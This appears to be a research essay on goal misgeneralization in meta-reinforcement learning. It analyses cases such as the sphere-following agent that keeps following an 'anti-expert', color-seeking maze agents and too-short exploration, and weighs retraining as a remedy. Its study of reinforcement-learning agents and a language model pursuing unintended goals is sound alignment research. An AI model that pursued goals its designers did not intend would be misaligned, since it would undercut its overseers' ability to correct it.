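Failures on unfamiliar tasks are some of the best evidence about what a network pursues, because these tasks can separate goals that always went together in training, as earning reward and solving the puzzle did for the Sokoban agent. But these failures are easy to misread. The network may have lost its competence, it may still seek reward but have a false belief about where the reward is, or it may competently pursue something else. The fault can also arise at either level. The outer loop may have put a bad assumption into the weights, or the inner loop may have drawn a bad conclusion from what happened during the trial.

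A failure on an unfamiliar task is easier to interpret if we know whether the task prior, the trial length, or a cue's correlation with reward changed between training and testing.

### When the task prior changes

Wang and colleagues trained networks on five families of two-armed slot machines and tested them on all five. In one family, the two arms' payout probabilities were independent. In the other four, they added up to 1. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in an easy family, 0.25 and 0.75 in a medium one, and 0.4 and 0.6 in a hard one. In the last of these four, the left arm's probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

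Training on any of the linked families hurt performance on independent machines. Networks trained on independent arms also did worse on linked machines than networks trained on linked ones, because they had not learned that a loss on one arm is evidence for the other. Transfer within the linked families was often good. Networks trained on easy or medium machines did well on the much wider last family, and training on medium machines prepared networks for hard ones about as well as training on hard machines did.

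Bayesian theory explains most of this. On a linked machine, a win on the left arm carries the same information as a loss on the right arm, so the player learns equally from either arm and never has to give up reward to explore. The best rule is to pull left if the left arm's wins plus the right arm's losses outnumber the left arm's losses plus the right arm's wins. This rule is Bayes-optimal for all four linked families because none of them favors either side. Theory therefore predicts good transfer among these families and poor performance on independent machines, where a loss on one arm gives no information about the other.

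But Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on hard machines transferred poorly to the other linked families. These networks presumably never learned the optimal rule for hard machines, because a network that had learned it would also play easy ones optimally. For the same reason, a false prior can't explain the poor transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be the cause. If so, the outer loop failed to produce a competent learner, and the poor transfer is no evidence about the networks' goals.

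### A reward seeker with a false belief

We can calculate how a false prior affects a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose the agent is optimal for the easy machines, so it assumes that one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, with even odds on which is which. It then meets a machine whose arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6.

A win on an arm multiplies the agent's odds that this is the good arm by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a loss divides them by 9. Let D be the number of ninefold steps by which the evidence favors the arm that is really better. D is negative when the evidence favors the worse arm. The agent pulls whichever arm the evidence favors and chooses at random when D is zero, so D follows a random walk:

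| Value of D | Arm pulled | Chance that D rises | Chance that D falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Either, at random | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Below 0 | Worse | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The figure of 0.65 is the average of the chance of a win on the better arm (0.9) and the chance of a loss on the worse arm (0.4).

The agent settles on an arm for good when D leaves zero and never comes back. Suppose a walk moves away from zero with probability p and toward it with a smaller probability q. Let x be its chance of ever returning from one step away. It can return at once, or move a step further out and then have to come back two steps, so x = q + px². The relevant solution is x = q/p. From D = 1, the chance of returning is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the agent stays with the better arm with probability 8/9. From D = −1, the chance of returning is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so it stays with the worse arm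 with probability 1/3. Each time D leaves zero, the possible outcomes are

settling on the better arm: 0.65 × 8/9 ≈ 0.578

settling on the worse arm: 0.35 × 1/3 ≈ 0.117

and otherwise a return to zero, where the process starts again. The overall chance of settling on the worse arm is therefore

0.117 / (0.117 + 0.578) ≈ 0.168

So in 16.8% of trials, the agent ends up earning 0.6 per pull when it could have earned 0.9. More experience with that arm doesn't help, because the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.1 possible. After 60 wins and 40 losses, its odds in favor of 0.9 are 9²⁰ to 1, while most people would conclude that the arm pays about 60% of the time.

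The agent has a different problem when both arms pay less than half the time. With payouts of 0.4 and 0.1, D keeps returning to zero, so the agent never settles, and in the long run it spends a fifth of its pulls on the worse arm. It settles reliably on the better arm only if one arm pays more than half the time and the other pays less, which is true of half of all independent machines. Wang's linked-arm networks may have had a similar problem, though the published scores don't show which machines they did badly on.

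This agent seeks reward at every pull by taking the arm it believes has the higher expected payout. But someone who watched it stay with the worse arm could reasonably describe it as satisfied with any arm that wins more often than it loses. They could also suppose that it knew both payout rates and valued a payout from the worse arm more than 1.5 times as much as one from the better arm.

Watching for longer doesn't necessarily settle the matter. An agent that maximizes expected value chooses the action a with the highest value of

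Σ_τ P(τ | h) · U(τ, a)

where P(τ | h) is its belief in task τ after history h, and U(τ, a) is how much it values the result of a in that task. If we double the weight on one task and halve the value of everything that can happen in it, all the comparisons between actions stay the same. Choices reveal the product of belief and value, so we can explain a strange choice by changing either one.

A better test changes the evidence while leaving the possible goals alone. Suppose we make the agent pull the better arm 30 times and it pays out 27 times. This moves D up by 24 steps, enough to reverse the worse arm's 20-step lead. An agent with a false belief now switches, while an agent that values the worse arm's payouts for their own sake does not. Run and Ding describe a general version of this test for in-context learners, in which the experimenter pairs the same observation with different contexts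 and checks that the actions change in the direction the context implies and that the results improve.

Switching would be good evidence that the network had a false belief, but a failure to switch would be harder to interpret, because a network that had stopped responding to payouts wouldn't switch either.

### Recent in-context learners on new tasks

Newer systems have had mixed results when tasks change. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. When the environment's layout was also new, a random baseline often matched or beat both methods. Longer contexts didn't consistently improve performance even in the benchmark's easier track, so the networks apparently made little use of the extra history to work out what kind of teammate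 they had. These failures look like lost competence. Scores alone can't rule out that the networks were skillfully pursuing some goal that earned no reward, but nothing in the results suggests that they were.

Other systems have handled unfamiliar tasks better. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one network on six types of grid-world task and tested it on four new types. The network improved from early to later episodes with its weights frozen, and it adapted faster than other methods based on algorithm distillation. The paper acknowledges the criticism that the "new" tasks in many such tests are only slight variations on the old ones.

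*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained simulated robots on the lower part of a range of target speeds or directions and tested them on the upper part. Its method consistently outperformed the alternatives. The paper attributes this to a learned model of how the robot moves, which stays valid when only the target changes. That explanation is plausible, though the comparison doesn't show how close the robots came to their new targets.

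Performance on unfamiliar tasks seems to depend heavily on what stays the same between training and testing. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) illustrates this without reinforcement learning. All of its tasks are linear relationships, and the training set covers only some of them, so a network that has learned to fit any linear relationship could handle the rest. The robots' physics also stayed the same, but Wang's linked-arm networks were tested without the one regularity that made their strategy work.

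A change in tasks can also expose a habit that needed no inference at all. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language models as long-running agents, analyzes a minimal case with two visible contexts, each with its own best action. The policy's log-odds of choosing action 1 are

(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

where z describes the context. The w terms let the choice depend on the context, while the b terms favor one action in every context. If training presents the two contexts about equally often, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm provably converges to a policy that uses the context. If one context is too common, the b terms come to favor its action everywhere, and the policy generalizes poorly.

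Each rewarded choice of action 1 raises b₁ as well as w₁, and only an equal number of rewarded choices of action 2 can cancel the effect on the b terms. On a new task, the resulting policy would look as if it preferred action 1, which could also be described as a prior belief that action 1 is usually right. Under either description, the bias comes from the outer loop rather than from reasoning within the trial.

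### When trials are longer than in training

Duan's maze networks trained on 5 × 5 mazes with two episodes in each. Duan and colleagues also tested them on 9 × 9 mazes, with four times as many steps allowed per episode, and let them continue for five episodes. These are the results for the best training run, with path lengths averaged over successful attempts:

| Episode | Steps, small mazes | Steps, large mazes | Success, small | Success, large |
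|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The second attempt took no longer than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes, but in only 71.4% of the large ones.

The network still reached the target in nearly all of the large mazes, so there is no sign of a new goal. It had become worse at using what it had learned in the first episode, which is a partial loss of competence in the inner loop. Its paths also became longer from the second episode to the third in both sizes of maze, although the target never moved and a network with a good memory should have taken no longer. Training trials always ended after the second episode, so the meta-training objective did not reward remembering the target beyond that point, and apparently the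 network didn't remember it quite as well.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) examined how trial length affects whether a network learns to learn. In their simplest task, one arm always pays 0. The other arm's average payout μ is drawn for each trial from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ, so it is usually the worse arm but occasionally much better.

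Suppose σ is 1 and individual payouts don't vary around μ, so a single pull reveals it. Trying the uncertain arm once costs 1 on average. The player can then use it for the rest of the trial if μ is positive, which gains about 0.083 per remaining pull when averaged over all trials. In a trial of T pulls, trying it is therefore worth

−1 + 0.083 × (T − 1)

Trying the arm is worth about −0.25 in a trial of ten pulls and +7.2 in a trial of a hundred, so the player should try it only if the trial has at least 14 pulls. A network trained on ten-pull trials would be right never to try the arm, but it might keep avoiding it and earning zero when given a hundred pulls.

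Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks under many combinations of trial length, σ and payout noise. The networks behaved much as the theory predicted, either exploring and learning or always choosing the safe arm. But close to the boundary between these two strategies, the outcome depended on chance. When they trained 1,000 networks on a task where learning was slightly better, some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm.

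Lange and Sprekeler found the same effect in a grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places far from the start. Networks trained on short trials walked to the small reward repeatedly, while those trained on longer trials searched for the bigger ones. When the networks were tested on trials longer or shorter than those in training, their reward per step fell as the difference grew.

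A network that keeps collecting the smallest reward through a long trial is repeating the behavior that earned the most reward in its shorter training trials. This can look like a preference for that reward or a dislike of risk. We could also say that the network falsely believes the trial is about to end, but nothing shows that it represents the time remaining, and it may simply never have learned to search. I would class this as missing competence rather than a wrong goal, because the outer loop did optimize reward, but over trials that were too short.

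By contrast, when networks trained on longer trials had too little time left to reach their usual reward, they switched to the small one that was easier to reach. Their choices evidently depended on how much reward they could still collect, at least within the range of times they had trained on.

A change in episode length can also expose what looks more like a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where apples add reward, monsters reduce it, and shields are useful only for destroying monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, while one trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

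This agent could see the whole grid and knew how to collect apples, so neither missing information nor lost competence seems to explain its behavior. A false belief is unlikely but possible, since the agent might have been acting as if the monsters would come back. The example shows the outer loop leaving a goal undetermined, with no inner learner involved. It isn't meta-RL, because the rules never change and the agent has no hidden task to work out.

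### When a cue stops going along with reward

The agent that followed a bot from sphere to sphere is a better case for meta-RL. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it in three-dimensional worlds with randomly placed obstacles and colored spheres. In each world, the agent had to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order. It received a reward of 1 for entering its first sphere and for each correct sphere after that, and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, since the agent may go around the cycle in either direction.

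The expert partner in training sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route. An additional loss trained the network to predict where its partner was. With its weights frozen, the trained network could learn the order from a partner in an unfamiliar world and keep following it after the partner left. This is an inner loop because the network adapts quickly to a hidden task, although it can learn from the partner without using reward.

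Shah and colleagues tested it in worlds with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. A follower of their "anti-expert" gains 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for each one after that, so ten visits would total −8. The trained agent kept following the anti-expert, even though its observations included its past reward.

The agent still navigated as well as ever, so it had not lost its competence. This is goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, with "follow the partner" as the behavioral objective. But a false belief would also explain the behavior. The partner was always right in training, so an agent that sought only reward might have learned to trust it completely.

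That trust would have to be extremely strong. Suppose the agent thinks that one partner in a million is bad. It always gets a penalty with a bad partner, and gets one 5% of the time with a good partner because of its own slips. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by 20, so after five penalties those odds are about 3 to 1. A reward seeker that started with even this much suspicion should soon have stopped following.

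So either the network assigned almost no probability to a partner being bad, or it had never learned to use reward to decide whether to follow. The second explanation seems simpler to me. In both cases the cause is the outer loop, which never trained the network with a partner it should doubt. A further test could let the agent learn the correct order alone, from its rewards, before introducing the anti-expert. If the agent then followed the anti-expert instead of the order that had been earning reward, a false belief about the order would be a much less convincing explanation.

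An ambiguous cue can also appear in the context. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher handled new problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question first". The outer loop had only trained Gopher to predict text, so this error came from what it inferred from the prompt. Adding an example with no unknowns might well have corrected it without any change to the weights.

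### The gem and star maze

Leike cites a maze agent that preferred a yellow star to a red gem as evidence for inner misalignment. The published paper by Langosco and colleagues describes different objects. Their agent trained on a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. In both versions, the agent followed color rather than shape.

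This system isn't meta-RL in the sense used here, because it had no inner loop to adapt to each new maze. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their feedforward networks had no memory from one step to the next. The network received only the image, and reaching the goal ended the episode, so it could not learn from a reward and then try again. The same limitation applies to Brown and Young's maze agents, whose episodes also ended at the goal, with a new maze each time.

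The experiment is still relevant to Leike's rewardless bandit because it shows how a network's stand-in for the reward function can go wrong, but it is evidence only about the outer loop.

Some of the apparent preference for color could have been a failure to see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redesigned the objects to remove this difference, most of the agents they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

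When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, and the network receives the red, green and blue channels separately. Nothing in training favored using the red or the green channel to detect yellow. The researchers concluded that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel tended to prefer green lines, while those using the red channel did not. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split about evenly.

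These agents differed only in the random seed used for training, which set their initial weights and the mazes they saw. In a further group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. All of them had the same base objective and intended goal. "It responds to the red channel" is closer to what the outer loop produced than "it pursues yellow things", though the second would be a reasonable summary of many of the original agents.

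### Whether retraining would fix these failures

Leike's remedy, retraining on the new tasks with a trusted reward, is attractive partly because it doesn't require deciding whether the network had a false belief or a wrong goal. If the mistake lowers the reward on the new tasks, training should push against it in either case.

Retraining looks like a good remedy for several of these failures. Networks trained on independent slot machines play them well, and the reward is not in dispute. Retraining may not have to cover every new situation. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere. The sphere-following agent's creators suggest training it with a wider range of partners, including some it should not copy.

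A network can fail to learn to explore even when its reward is correct, because if it never tries a bandit's uncertain arm, it gets no experience of the rewards that arm can give. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with the correct reward on a task where learning was the better strategy, and some still settled into never exploring. Norman and Clune's bandit networks did the same. In such cases, the outer loop needs a way to explore as well as the right objective.

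Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is close to a direct test of Leike's proposal, because the agent never stops training. It gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly everything and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. The reward was correct throughout. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty grid stayed empty, the agent wiped out the trees, and further training could not help.

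Leike's proposal allows for such cases by requiring safe exploration and quick updates to the reward. It seems to me to depend mostly on these conditions, since retraining is an ordinary engineering step when they are met but may come too late otherwise.

The trusted reward also has to cover choices that the original training left open. Leike concedes that it is in a way unreasonable to expect the maze agent to know whether color or shape matters. Someone has to decide, and the retrained network will then choose correctly between red lines and yellow gems. It may still have some other arbitrary preference that the new tasks don't reveal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest testing again after every retraining, because a new seed alone can change what an agent prefers.

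A falling score would immediately reveal the sphere-following agent's failure, but in Leike's rewardless setting nobody sees a score during use. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. With the maze agents, this would have flagged the choice between a red line and a green line, on which the seeds split, but it would often have missed the choice between the yellow gem and the red line, because most of the agents chose the same one.

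Some failures may not require retraining. Run and Ding warn against assuming that a frozen model lacks the ability to cope just because it fails after the rewards change. The process that selects records for its context may be supplying evidence about a task that no longer exists, in which case the selection process needs repair.
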